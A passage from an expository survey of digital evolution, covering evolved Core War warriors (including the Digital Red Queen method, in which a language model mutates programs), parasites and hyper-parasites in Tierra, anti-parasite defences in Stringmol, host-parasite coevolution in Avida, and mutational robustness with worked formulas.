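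Perry suspected that survival and attack compete, since in some generations wins rose while ties fell. Ten years later, Andersen's much faster system gave better evidence. When Andersen scored warriors only against other evolved warriors, with a basic set of instructions, the populations often never evolved beyond harmless endless loops. After four days and 88 generations, the best warrior in one such population was completely stable but scored 4.5 out of 300 against a benchmark of twelve human-written opponents. Most decent human-written warriors score over 100 on that benchmark.

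Warriors that had to fight human-written opponents evolved sophisticated attacks with the same instructions. Andersen explains that among weak opponents, staying alive brings a huge gain in points, and further wins are rare. Against strong opponents, a warrior that sits still gets killed. Selection for staying alive can produce either harmless loops or attackers, depending on the other programs in memory.

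Richer instructions also helped. Andersen added a way to refer to an address that changes the stored number as a side effect, which makes a bombing loop much shorter. With it, a population whose programs were scored only against each other evolved a bomber by the third generation, in under ten minutes.

Selection against one opponent produced a specialist. Rave, an advanced human-written scanner, beat nearly all of Andersen's other evolved warriors in 80% to 100% of battles. A warrior bred from random code to fight only Rave won half its battles and tied another 30%. Its bombs fell in a pattern that matched the length of Rave's running code.

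Evolution also works in a related game, CodeGuru, whose programs use real assembly language. In *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment*, Maliukov, Elyasaf and colleagues (2024) evolved programs from scratch. These programs outperformed 78% of past human-written winners and were significantly shorter. The language model they tried for comparison could not write a winning program.

### Digital Red Queen

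A language model can still be useful if selection picks among its attempts. In January 2026, researchers at MIT and Sakana AI used one to mutate Core War programs. Their method, Digital Red Queen, is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting just to hold their own against rivals that also adapt. The hypothesis takes its name from a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

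In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) begin each run with one warrior. In the first round, they evolve a second warrior to beat it. In the next, they evolve a third to beat the first two in a battle that includes all three. Each round's champion stays unchanged and joins the opponents in every later round.

Within a round, the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short Redcode manual, the code of an existing warrior, and a request to change that code in ways that might improve it. The prompt does not include the results of the warrior's battles. The simulator tests the new version in 20 battles from random starting positions and averages the results.

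The researchers keep the best warriors in a grid instead of a single ranking. One axis of the grid is how many processes a warrior starts, and the other is how much of the memory it uses. A new warrior competes only with the holder of its cell. This keeps unusual warriors available as starting points even if they still perform poorly. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the champions became clearly weaker, especially in later rounds.

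The fitness of warrior i in a battle among N warriors that lasts T time steps is

Fitness(i) = Σ<sub>τ=1…T</sub> (N / T) × A<sub>i</sub>(τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>j</sub>(τ)

where A<sub>i</sub>(τ) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step τ and 0 if it is dead. Each step hands out N/T points, and the living warriors share them equally. Take two warriors and the experiment's limit of 80,000 steps. If both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5, while the survivor collects 0.5 from the first half and the full 1 from the second, for a total of 1.5. A warrior that kills its rival almost at once scores nearly 2.

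The formula gives no separate credit for a kill, so a survivor gains just as much if its rival executes its own bomb. But an attacker can make its rival die sooner, so the formula rewards attack as well as survival.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. This produced a separate specialist for every opponent.

| Warriors tested | Share of the 294 human-written warriors |
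|---|---|
| One warrior as the language model first wrote it, on average | 1.7% beaten |
| Eight such warriors counted together | 22.1% beaten by at least one |
| All the evolved specialists counted together | 89.1% beaten, and 96.3% beaten or tied, by at least one |
| One evolved specialist, on average | 27.9% beaten or tied |

The 96.3% is a score for the whole collection, which gets credit whenever any member avoids defeat. On its own, the average specialist loses to more than two thirds of the human-written warriors, so like Andersen's Rave-killer it is mostly suited to fighting one opponent. These figures also don't isolate the effect of selection, because evolution had 1,000 steps of mutation and testing for each opponent, compared with eight attempts without selection. The 1.7% comes from a small model from April 2025 and is a poor guide to what current models can write.

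The multi-round experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. The researchers measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors it beat or tied one-on-one. Average generality rose over the rounds, although no run used this larger set as its target. A single warrior, which the researchers chose as a strong example, beat 80% of the human-written warriors.

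Champions from separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour, measured by their scores against the 317 opponents. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. They also used a second model to turn each program's text into a list of numbers, and found that the code did not converge, since these lists stayed as varied across runs as before. The text still carries some information about strength, because a simple statistical model could use the numbers to predict about 46% of the variation in generality.

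The convergence is weak. It appears only in the statistics of many runs, and according to the fitted curves, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of it may come from improvement alone, because warriors that beat more and more of the same opponents must end up with more similar lists of scores. Two warriors with matching lists could still win in different ways.

Testing new warriors against the whole history of champions also makes a run less likely to cycle through the same strategies. If a new warrior has to beat only the latest champion, a run can go from bomber to replicator to scanner and back to bomber without the warriors getting any better overall. The researchers counted trios of champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. They found 77% fewer of these cycles when new warriors faced up to ten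 earlier champions instead of one.

### Redundancy

The most successful warriors in the Digital Red Queen grids started many processes and used little of the memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more of the memory did better. Kumar and colleagues averaged these results over 1,920 grids from different rounds. Fitness in each round depended on different opponents, so the averages are a rough guide.

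Redundancy probably evolved because the fitness formula counts a warrior with one process left as just as alive as one with 8,000, the most that the simulator allows. A rival therefore has to kill every process to stop a warrior from scoring. The formula gives no points for splitting itself, so redundancy is a response to the score and the rules together. Warriors could not have evolved this form of redundancy under the original 1984 rules, which gave each of them only one pointer.

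The search did not discover this redundancy entirely from scratch. The grid reserved places for warriors with many processes, so the search was bound to keep some, although these warriors received no extra fitness. The language model's instructions also included well-known human-written warriors as examples, and people had been writing replicators since the 1980s.

The older experiments had no language model to supply human ideas. Loops built on SPL often evolved in Andersen's populations. Andersen put four SPLs at the start of some random programs, which helped them survive early on but had no clear long-term benefit. In one evolved bomber, only three of the ten instructions did anything, and two of those were SPLs.

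In *rdrc*, Dave Hillis gives the code of an evolved five-instruction warrior that reached eighth place in a continuing online competition. Its first two instructions are both SPL 0. A process that runs SPL 0 moves on to the next instruction and leaves behind a second process that will run the same SPL on its turn. As long as a process remains there, new processes keep replacing any that die further along.

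Andersen also found that a mutation seldom killed an evolved warrior and usually only lowered its score, probably because of these split-based loops. Attacks in Core War also change a warrior's code, so a warrior that keeps running after a random change to one of its instructions is more likely to keep running after a rival's bomb lands there.

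## Parasites and the defences that evolve against them

Core War programs attack by overwriting their rivals. Tierra's write protection prevents this, but programs that depend on their neighbours' code still usually evolve within a few million executed instructions, and some later programs evolve the ability to take over a neighbour's processor.

### How the ancestor copies itself

The layout of Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor helps explain how one program can exploit another. Ray numbers the ancestor's instructions from 0 to 79.

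| Instructions | What they do |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The pattern 1111 marks the beginning of the program |
| 4–22 | Find the beginning and the end, and subtract one address from the other to get the length |
| 23–39 | The reproduction loop: reserve memory for an offspring, call the copy procedure, divide, and start again |
| 40–74 | The copy procedure, which begins with the pattern 1100 |
| 75–79 | The pattern 1110 marks the end, followed by one filler instruction |

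Every program in the soup has its own simulated processor, with an instruction pointer, a small stack and four registers. Once the ancestor has measured itself, it keeps its starting address in one register and its length in another. When it reserves memory for an offspring, it puts the new block's address in a third.

The copy procedure works entirely from these registers. It copies one instruction from the parent's address to the offspring's address, moves both addresses forward by one, subtracts one from the length, and repeats until the length reaches zero. It will copy whatever the registers point to, because nothing in the procedure specifies which program to copy.

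The parent then executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the offspring its own processor and ends the parent's write access to the new block. The parent goes back to the start of the reproduction loop and uses the stored address and length for its next offspring, without measuring itself again.

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the ancestor and its descendants number about 375 and fill 80% of the soup. The reaper then starts removing programs.

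### One flipped bit

Instruction 42 is the third symbol of the pattern 1100, which marks the copy procedure. If its lowest bit flips, the pattern becomes 1110, which also marks the end of the program. A newborn program with this mutation searches forward for its end, finds the altered pattern at instructions 40 to 43, and calculates its length as 45 instead of 80.

The mutant reserves a block of memory for 45 instructions and needs a copy procedure to fill it. It still contains the code for one, but not the pattern that would lead its pointer there, so it has to use a neighbour's. Its offspring receives only instructions 0 to 44, which don't include the copy procedure. The offspring also inherits the altered pattern near its end, so it correctly measures its length as 45, and its own offspring are the same length.

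Ray's software names each genotype by its length and three letters that show the order of discovery. The ancestor is 80aaa and this parasite is 45aaa. The parasite cannot reproduce on its own, but it can in a soup that also contains the ancestor.

1. It measures itself, so its registers hold its own starting address and a length of 45.
2. It reserves a block of memory for its offspring.
3. It calls the copy procedure. The call is followed by the pattern 0011, so the system looks for the nearest 1100 and finds it inside a neighbour.
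4. The parasite's pointer moves into the neighbour and runs the copy procedure there. The registers still belong to the parasite's processor, so the procedure copies the parasite.
5. The procedure ends with a "return" instruction, which sends the pointer back to the parasite, and the parasite divides.

Write protection doesn't prevent any of this, because the parasite writes only to the block of memory it has reserved, where it is allowed to write. The host's code stays the same, and its processor keeps working. The parasite uses the host's code but none of its processor time, so it is not tampering with the host. The host loses only because it has to compete for space with a program that copies itself faster. The copy loop takes ten steps per instruction, so leaving out 35 instructions saves the parasite about 350 steps.

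Ray reports that parasites typically begin to emerge within the first few million executed instructions, which is unsurprising given the mutation rates. When the ancestor is copied, Tierra flips a bit in one of every 12 to 31 copies. The ancestor has 400 bits, so a particular flip that produces a parasite should occur about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births, or every 4 to 10 million executed instructions. Bit flips elsewhere in the soup shorten the wait, as would any other mutation that produces a parasite.

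Parasites can multiply only while hosts are nearby. The search for a matching pattern usually extends 200 to 400 instructions, about the length of three to five ancestors. When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copy procedure within this range. Each failed call counts as an error and moves the parasite up the reaper's queue. As the parasites die, the hosts recover, and then the parasites increase again. Ray found that, with mutation switched off, the numbers of 45aaa and the ancestor rose and fell in cycles like those in textbook predator-prey models.

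Parasites can also help keep a community diverse. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths into one soup, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When Ray added the parasite 45aaa to the same starting community, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. Ray apparently did only one run of each kind, so the result is only suggestive.

In these experiments, Ray also had to require that programs produce exact copies, because parasites mix up genomes even without mutation. Ray thinks this probably happens because parasites cannot distinguish a living program's code from that of an unfinished program or a dead one, whose code the reaper leaves in the soup.

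### Resistance

Programs of length 79 dominated some of Ray's evolving soups for long periods. Parasites kept appearing in these soups but failed to spread. To test this resistance, Ray placed one parasite of the genotype 45aaa between two programs of the genotype 79aab. The parasite reproduced a little at first and then disappeared. When Ray ran the same test with the ancestor instead of 79aab, the parasite and host coexisted indefinitely.

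Occasionally, parasites of length 51 invaded a soup dominated by programs of length 79. Ray tested fifteen length-51 genotypes against 79aab, and only 51aao could persist. It is a direct descendant of 45aaa in which seven instructions of unknown origin replace instruction 39, a filler that separates two patterns in the ancestor.

Ray's original account doesn't explain how 79aab resists parasites or how 51aao gets past that resistance. A later summary, *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994), may help explain this. It reports that parasites can get round a host's immunity by measuring themselves again before every copy. This would help if running the host's code left the wrong values in the parasite's registers, because measuring again would correct them before the next copy. A parasite that measured itself only once would make bad copies. It is unclear whether this happened between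 79aab and 51aao.

### Taking over a processor without overwriting anything

A parasite's pointer has to enter its host to run the copy procedure, and the host's code then determines what the parasite's processor does. Ray found programs that exploit this and named them hyper-parasites, a biologist's term for parasites of parasites. One example, 80gai, differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions and behaves differently in two ways that matter here.

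In the ancestor, the copy procedure ends by returning to whichever program called it. In 80gai, it jumps to 80gai's own reproduction loop instead, so a parasite's pointer never returns to the parasite. 80gai also measures itself again after every copy, which puts its own address and length into the registers of whichever processor is running the code, including a parasite's.

In the example below, a 45-instruction parasite sits at address 1000 and 80gai at address 1100. The addresses are invented, but the steps follow Ray's description.

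| Step | Where the parasite's pointer is | Address and length in the parasite's registers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parasite measures itself and reserves memory | Parasite | 1000 and 45 | A block of 45 is ready |
| It calls the nearest copy procedure | 80gai | 1000 and 45 | The block fills with a copy of the parasite |
| The procedure jumps to 80gai's reproduction loop | 80gai | 1000 and 45 | The parasite's offspring is born |
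| The pointer runs 80gai's measuring code | 80gai | 1100 and 80 | The parasite's own address and length are gone |
| The pointer continues round 80gai's loop | 80gai | 1100 and 80 | The parasite's processor makes a copy of 80gai, then another, and so on |

Again, every write is legal. Tierra protects blocks of memory in the soup, but a processor's registers are outside the soup and change when that processor executes an instruction, whichever program the instruction belongs to. After the takeover, the parasite's processor uses the parasite's own permissions to reserve new blocks and write copies of 80gai into them.

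This is tampering with another program's execution, even though all 45 of the parasite's instructions are still intact. Self-preservation can mean that a program keeps running or that its lineage continues, and the takeover separates the two. The parasite's processor keeps running, and probably makes few errors because it is running working code, so the reaper is not especially likely to remove it soon. But the processor no longer benefits the parasite's lineage.

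Among hyper-parasites, a parasite leaves at most one offspring, so parasite numbers cannot grow. In his 1996 page *hyper-parasites*, Ray explains that the host effectively gains a second processor and can produce two offspring at once, and that such hosts can rapidly eliminate the parasites. Unlike the parasite 45aaa, the hyper-parasite 80gai can also reproduce alone, so it is not strictly a parasite, despite Ray's name for it.

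### Relying on a neighbour

Once hyper-parasites have eliminated the parasites, most programs in the soup are closely related. Ray found that programs then evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and he suggests that the close relationship made this possible. Close relatedness is the usual setting for kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps its carriers' relatives.

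The program 61acg has lost the ability to find its own beginning, and it can reproduce only if a similar program sits just before it in memory. To measure itself again, it jumps to a pattern that occurs at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. The nearest match is at the end of the neighbour, so the instruction pointer lands there, runs off the end of the neighbour, and enters the beginning of 61acg.

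The advantage seems to be smaller size. The program has 61 instructions, 24% fewer than the ancestor, partly because its patterns have three symbols instead of four. Three symbols allow only eight different patterns, so a program has to use some of them for two purposes. Landing in a neighbour's tail lets 61acg work with fewer patterns.

Another program can exploit this arrangement. The cheater 27aab, which has only 27 instructions, works when it lies between two such programs. The second program's pointer jumps to the first one's tail as before, but when it runs off the end it enters the cheater. The cheater's code loads its own address and length into the registers, then sends the pointer to a place in the second program after the measuring code. The second program's processor therefore copies the cheater.

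Like 80gai, the cheater 27aab changes a processor's registers without overwriting any code. 80gai can take over a pointer only when the pointer comes to use 80gai's copy procedure, whereas 27aab takes over a pointer on its way from a program back to that same program. This arrangement involves three programs at once, which may be unusual, because *Tierra's missing neutrality* reports that very few interactions in Tierra involve more than two.

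The sequence from the first parasites to the cheaters took place within a billion executed instructions. Ray traced it by examining individual genotypes and testing some of them against each other. These tests show that the mechanisms work, but they don't show how often a new soup would go through the same stages.

### Did any program learn to work the reaper's queue?

In principle, programs in Tierra could also have evolved to delay their own deaths. For example, a program could move down the reaper's queue by executing the two difficult instructions more often than reproduction requires.

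Neither Ray's papers nor the review by Spirov (2023), *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, reports a program that evolved to do this. It may still have happened, because Ray's software saved tens of thousands of genotypes and Ray describes only a few in detail. A plausible reason it might be rare is that extra instructions take time and space, and a program that lives longer but copies itself more slowly may leave fewer descendants.

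The shortest replicator that Ray lists has 22 instructions and makes an avoidable error. Its "divide" instruction comes before the code that reserves memory for an offspring, so it fails the first time it runs. The error counts against the program in the queue, but it happens only once, and the program still did well. It executes only 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839.

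Ray reports a program that gained from the rules for sharing processor time. In that run, the length of a program's turn on the processor was proportional to the size of its memory block. After fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a program that was 36 instructions long but doubled its measured length before reserving a block for its offspring. The offspring therefore occupied a block of 72 and received twice as much processor time. The copy loop had also changed to subtract two from the length for every instruction it copied, so it still stopped in the right place. The program had no special way of avoiding the reaper.

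### Defences in Stringmol

In Tierra, a parasite finds a copy procedure and runs it on itself. *What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) describes Stringmol, a platform inspired by early theories of life based on RNA. Its programs, called strings, are built to copy other strings instead of themselves.

Two strings bind with a probability that depends on how well parts of their sequences match. The match also determines which string's code runs first. The pair then executes one instruction per time step, and execution may move back and forth between the two strings. Any new string they produce goes into a free neighbouring cell, or disappears if there is none. At every step, strings have a fixed chance of decaying, and a pair that decays is lost along with any unfinished copy.

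The original hand-written string copies whichever string it binds to as the second partner. A mutant that has lost its copying code can still be copied if it keeps the part that binds. It is usually shorter, so copying it takes less time. In early experiments, where any string could meet any other, these parasites multiplied until no working replicators remained, and then the whole population died out.

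In 2021, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg placed the strings on a grid, where each could react only with its neighbours. As Spirov recounts, populations still often died out early, because parasites appeared almost at once. But if a population lasted long enough, replicators and parasites formed moving waves. Parasites that used up the nearby replicators had nothing left to copy them, while replicators elsewhere could spread into the empty cells. These populations kept evolving for a long time and developed defences.

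One defence was slower copying, which reduces the parasites' advantage. Suppose a replicator takes 60 time steps to copy and a parasite takes 20, so the parasite is copied three times as fast. If the replicators evolve a delay of 200 steps before any copying starts, the times become 260 and 220, and the replicator takes only 18% longer than the parasite.

The delay makes a pair more likely to decay before it finishes copying. In a hypothetical example where a pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of decaying at each step, about 94% of 60-step copies would be completed, but only 77% of 260-step copies. In the actual experiments, Stepney and Hickinbotham report that copying slowed in surviving populations while the number of strings grew.

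Strings also evolved reactions that run for many steps and produce nothing. These reactions can protect against parasites because a bound string cannot bind to anything else. While a parasite is in one, it is unavailable for copying, although so is its partner.

Replicators also evolved ways to distinguish copies of themselves from parasites. Part of the explanation may be that execution increasingly moved back and forth between the two strings, which Stepney and Hickinbotham describe as a protection against parasites. If copying requires working code in both strings, the reaction fails when one has lost its copying code. The replicator would then distinguish between strings by what happens when their code runs, without a separate routine to compare their sequences.

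These defences did not always last. According to Spirov, replicators sometimes suppressed parasites so well that the parasites became rare. The replicators then lost their complicated defences and became shorter and simpler, until new parasites appeared and the trend reversed. Most new parasites arose by mutation from replicators rather than descending from earlier parasites. In Tierra, by contrast, the successful parasite 51aao descended directly from an earlier parasite, 45aaa.

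### Parasites without motives

Words such as "parasite" and "immunity" might seem to give programs motives they don't have, and Ray's language sometimes invites this objection. In the 1994 summary, he writes that a hyper-parasite "deceives" a parasite, and in the earlier paper, that a parasite calls a copy procedure with the "expectation" of getting control back. The parasite 45aaa has an instruction after the call, which its pointer reaches only if the copy procedure returns, but nothing in the program represents an expectation.

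For Tierra, it is easy to replace each of these words with a description of what the processors do.

| Word | What happens |
|---|---|
| Parasitism | A program without a working copy procedure runs a neighbour's |
| Immunity | A parasite that persists beside other hosts disappears beside this one |
| Deception | A pointer runs another program's code, which puts a different address and length into the processor's registers |
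| Cooperation | A program's jump lands in its neighbour's tail, and the pointer runs on into the program it came from |
| Cheating | A program between two others receives that pointer and loads its own address and length |

Stepney and Hickinbotham go further and define parasitism so that a computer can detect it automatically. They first define replication by its result. String A replicates string B if, after the two react, there are more copies of B than before. A string P is then parasitic on a string R if

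R replicates P, and P does not replicate R

The definition doesn't depend on where the copying code is or on what anyone thinks the strings are for. The researchers test it with mutation switched off, binding guaranteed and enough free space, so that a replicator that fails by chance isn't mistaken for a parasite.

Under this definition, parasitism is a relationship between two strings, not a permanent feature of either. P may be a parasite of R but able to replicate a third string, S. If S doesn't replicate P in return, S is the parasite in that pair.

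Stepney and Hickinbotham's definition also helps with a case that the usual description of a parasite fits poorly. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two incomplete programs, each with some of the code needed for copying. Neither could reproduce alone, but together both could. If a parasite is any program that depends on another's code, each is a parasite of the other. Stepney and Hickinbotham would call two strings that replicate each other mutual replicators and, if neither can replicate itself, a hypercycle. Their definition would need some adjustment for Tierra, where a program's own processor does the copying, but the distinction between one-way and two-way dependence still applies.

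The objection is therefore stronger against "deceives" than against "parasite". Biologists call a tapeworm a parasite without suggesting that it has a plan. Still, biological terms can affect what researchers notice. Ray, who trained as an ecologist, acknowledges that he found the kinds of relationship an ecologist would recognise, and expects the programs' less familiar properties to take longer to appreciate. Spirov describes biological terms as partly jargon in this field, useful only if writers and readers understand them the same way.

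### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Experimenters add parasites to Avida as a separate type of program, whereas Tierra's parasites emerged on their own. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that ordinary Avida programs cannot evolve into parasites. This makes Avida less useful for studying how parasitism begins, but it allows controlled experiments on what parasites do to their hosts.

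In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested whether parasites lead hosts to evolve more complex abilities. A host had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to get the resources it needed to reproduce. A parasite could infect a host only if they had at least one function in common, though their code for that function did not have to match. An infecting parasite slowed its host by taking 80% of the host's processor time.

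The researchers measured a function's complexity by the smallest number of NAND operations needed to perform it. NAND is a logic operation that gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. The simplest functions need one NAND. The most complex, EQU, which tests whether two bits are equal, needs five, and the shortest program that performs it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together. Hosts received no extra reward for harder functions.

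Each population started with a single host that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. It could grow to 14,400 hosts and ran for 500,000 updates. An update is long enough for each host to execute 30 instructions on average. In half of the main runs, the researchers added 400 parasites after 2,000 updates. The parasites also started with only NOT, so they could infect the original hosts.

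EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Zaman and colleagues cite an earlier Avida study in which EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations without parasites, but in that study the experimenters rewarded the simpler functions that lead up to EQU, giving larger rewards for harder ones. Parasites therefore came fairly close to matching the effect of those rewards.

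In Avida, any function protects a host as long as the parasites around it cannot perform it, and a complex function protects no better than a simple one. Hosts could in principle have switched back and forth between two easy functions indefinitely, with the parasites following them. The need to stay ahead of parasites therefore doesn't by itself explain why hosts evolved more complex functions.

Zaman and colleagues attribute the hosts' evolution of harder functions to a kind of memory in the parasite population. Most hosts performed only one function, because every additional function gives parasites another way to infect them. Parasites often performed four or five, including functions that were no longer common among hosts. A host lineage that returned to an old function would therefore still meet parasites able to infect it. To escape, it needed a new function, and once it had used the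 easy ones, new functions were usually harder.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing what the parasites could do.

| Treatment | What the researchers did | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | Hosts and parasites evolved together | Highest |
| Parasites removed | They eliminated the parasites halfway through | Lower than with coevolution, but higher than in hosts that never had parasites |
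| Frozen parasites | They fixed the mix of parasite genotypes at its halfway state from an earlier run | Lower than with coevolution, but higher than without parasites |
| Replayed parasites | They changed the mix as in an earlier run, whatever the present hosts did | Lower than with coevolution, but higher than without parasites |
| One-to-one challenges | They picked one resistant host, then one parasite able to infect it, and so on for 50 rounds | No different from hosts without parasites |

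The one-to-one challenges are the most informative because they test whether an arms race between individuals is enough to raise complexity. Hosts and parasites still had to overcome each other in every round, but complexity did not rise. Only one parasite survived each round, so parasites gained little from being able to infect older types of host, and hosts could return to simple functions. The frozen and replayed treatments show that a varied set of parasites raises complexity even if it cannot respond to the hosts, but less than parasites that keep evolving in response.

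Hosts that started out complex ended up at a similar level of complexity. When Zaman and colleagues began with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU, the hosts at first escaped by evolving simpler functions. As the parasites evolved these functions too, the hosts' complexity stopped falling, and it remained higher than that of hosts without parasites.

The rise in complexity depends partly on the experiment's rules. The experimenters decided that sharing a function allows infection, and all but one of the alternatives to NOT are harder than NOT. If many functions had been equally easy, hosts could have kept escaping without becoming more complex. The experiment measured complexity only in the hosts. The parasites came to perform more functions, which is different from becoming more complex.

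Complex functions occasionally freed the hosts of parasites. The parasites died out in 12 of the 50 coevolution runs, and in 11 of these the hosts had already evolved EQU or XOR, which needs four NANDs.

Parasites also changed what mutations did to their hosts. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from the end of each run and tested every possible change to a single instruction. They counted the changes that replaced one function with another while leaving the number of functions the same. These were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These hosts also performed harder functions, which could have explained some of the difference, but the difference remained when the researchers compared pairs of hosts that performed exactly the same functions.

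A single mutation of this kind lets an offspring escape the parasites that can infect its parent, without an intermediate stage in which it performs both functions and is vulnerable to more parasites. A genome that mutates in this way doesn't benefit the host that carries it, but the host's lineage is more likely to survive when parasites evolve to exploit the function it currently uses.

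## Robust lineages and self-sacrificing programs

Other experiments show the difference between an individual's success and its lineage's success more clearly than those with Avida's hosts and parasites. In these experiments, lineages spread even though their members kill themselves or copy themselves more slowly than their rivals do.

### Survival of the flattest

In *Evolution of mutational robustness*, Wilke and Adami (2003) describe an experiment they published with three colleagues in 2001. The researchers founded two populations from each of 40 strains of digital organisms. Both populations had the same environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the programs from the low-mutation populations tended to copy themselves faster.

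In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common genotype from the low-mutation population was more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two of those it was more than ten times as fast. The researchers then made the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete directly at a range of mutation rates. The faster type won every competition at low mutation rates, but at high rates the slower type drove it to extinction in all 12 pairs.

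This effect is known as "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing evolution as a landscape in which each point is a genotype, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and a point's height is how fast that genotype copies itself. The fast types sat on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations make offspring copy themselves much more slowly. The slow types sat on lower but flatter peaks, where many mutants copy themselves almost as fast as their parent.

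A program's own speed therefore doesn't determine whether its descendants will win. Wilke and Adami could predict the mutation rate at which the advantage switched from one strain to the other, but only by measuring each strain's average fitness, mutants included. In their example, the switch happened at a rate of about 1.25.

### How much speed is robustness worth?

A short calculation, following Ofria, Adami and Collier's *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, shows why the mutation rate matters so much. Suppose that every mutation either kills a program or leaves it working exactly as before. A program has ℓ instructions and copies itself at rate w. Each copied instruction mutates with probability R, and a share v of mutations, called the program's mutational robustness, is harmless.

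Copying one instruction does no damage if the instruction doesn't mutate (probability 1 − R) or if it mutates harmlessly (probability Rv). These add up to 1 − R(1 − v). The offspring works only if all ℓ instructions pass, which has the probability

(1 − R(1 − v))<sup>ℓ</sup> ≈ exp(−Rℓ(1 − v))

The approximation is close when R is small. With 100 instructions, a mutation rate of 1% and v = 0.2, the exact value is 0.448 and the approximation gives 0.449. Since Rℓ is the average number of mutations per copy, it is convenient to call it U. The rate at which a program produces working offspring is then

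growth = w × exp(−U(1 − v))

Take a fast type with w = 1.5 and v = 0.2, and a robust type with w = 1.0 and v = 0.6.

| Mutations per copy (U) | Growth of the fast type | Growth of the robust type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Without mutation, only speed counts. At two mutations per copy, the fast type loses 80% of its offspring and the robust type loses 55%, which is enough to reverse the result. The two are equal when

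U = ln(w<sub>fast</sub> / w<sub>robust</sub>) / (v<sub>robust</sub> − v<sub>fast</sub>) = 0.405 / 0.4 ≈ 1.01

The robust type can take over quickly. At U = 2, it grows from 1% of the population to half in about the time it needs to copy itself 31 times.

The crossing point depends on the assumptions. *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate* (2012) uses a linear version of the formula, w × (1 − U(1 − v)), which suits low mutation rates and makes the same two types cross at U ≈ 0.63. Mutations in Avida also vary in how harmful they are, so the formula is only a guide to the 2001 experiment. It still gives a sense of how extreme the two tenfold cases were. Even if every mutation killed the fast type and none harmed the slow one, the slow one would need at least ln 10, or about 2.3, mutations per copy to win.

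A robust strain usually starts as a single mutant that replicates more slowly than everything around it. Wilke and Adami report that such a mutant still has a chance of taking over whenever the strain it would grow into can outcompete the established one. That chance depends only slightly on the mutant's own speed and much more on what its mutated offspring are like.

### Where the robustness comes from

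Ofria and colleagues tested the prediction that higher mutation rates produce more robust programs. They held programs at 100 instructions and ran 100 trials at each of three mutation rates, equivalent to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 mutations per copy. They then tried every possible change to a single instruction of the most common genotype and measured the share of changes that did no harm. This share was higher at higher mutation rates.

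In all three groups, though, robustness slowly fell over the run. The experimenters were rewarding programs for logic operations, and each new operation used instructions that had previously done nothing, so mutations to those instructions were now harmful. Robustness therefore trades off against useful code as well as speed.

Because their length was fixed, these programs can't have become robust by adding padding. Wilke and Adami suggest that programs re-code the same information in a more fault-tolerant way, which can include redundancy and the loss of highly optimized functions, but they acknowledge that they don't understand well what makes a genome robust. Robustness in the Z80 soup is easier to explain. The LDIR programs tolerated mutations best because they had the fewest bytes that mattered for copying.

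In 2003, Wilke and Adami found no clear experimental proof in living things, even fast-mutating viruses, that a slower strain had beaten a faster one by tolerating mutations better. By 2017, microbes had evolved mutational robustness in experiments, but this did not prove that a slower strain could win this way.

### Small populations

Genetic drift, which is random change in how common a mutation is, can also do damage in a small population. A slightly harmful mutation can spread to every program by luck, because the programs without it happen to leave fewer offspring. As a rule of thumb, selection can't reliably remove a mutation that reduces fitness by less than 1/N in a population of N programs, which is 1% for 100 programs and 0.01% for 10,000.

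In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 programs, each for 100,000 generations. They took the most common genotype from each population and tested all 1,250 possible changes to a single instruction. The table gives the median shares.

| Effect of the change | Genotypes from small populations | Genotypes from large populations |
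|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Lowers fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Lowers fitness by 5% or more, but not lethal | 8% | 5% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

The third row matters most because drift can spread mutations that reduce fitness only slightly. The genotypes from small populations had about a third as many of these mutations. On average, though, mutants in both groups had about 61% of their parent's fitness, so these genotypes are not robust in the sense of tolerating a typical mutation well.

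To check whether the difference mattered, LaBar and Adami put every genotype into ten new populations of just 50 programs and let them evolve for 1,000 generations. The median loss of fitness was 1% for genotypes from small populations and 6% for genotypes from large ones.

A small population can climb a fitness peak made of many small improvements, but it can't stay there, because drift removes them. It ends up on a peak made of larger improvements, which selection is strong enough to preserve. LaBar and Adami stress that this mechanism differs from survival of the flattest, since robust programs did not outcompete fragile ones.

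Their mathematical model has one peak of each kind and gives the population size below which the robust peak becomes the likelier home, even though it is lower:

N<sub>crit</sub> = 1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ) / 2ε

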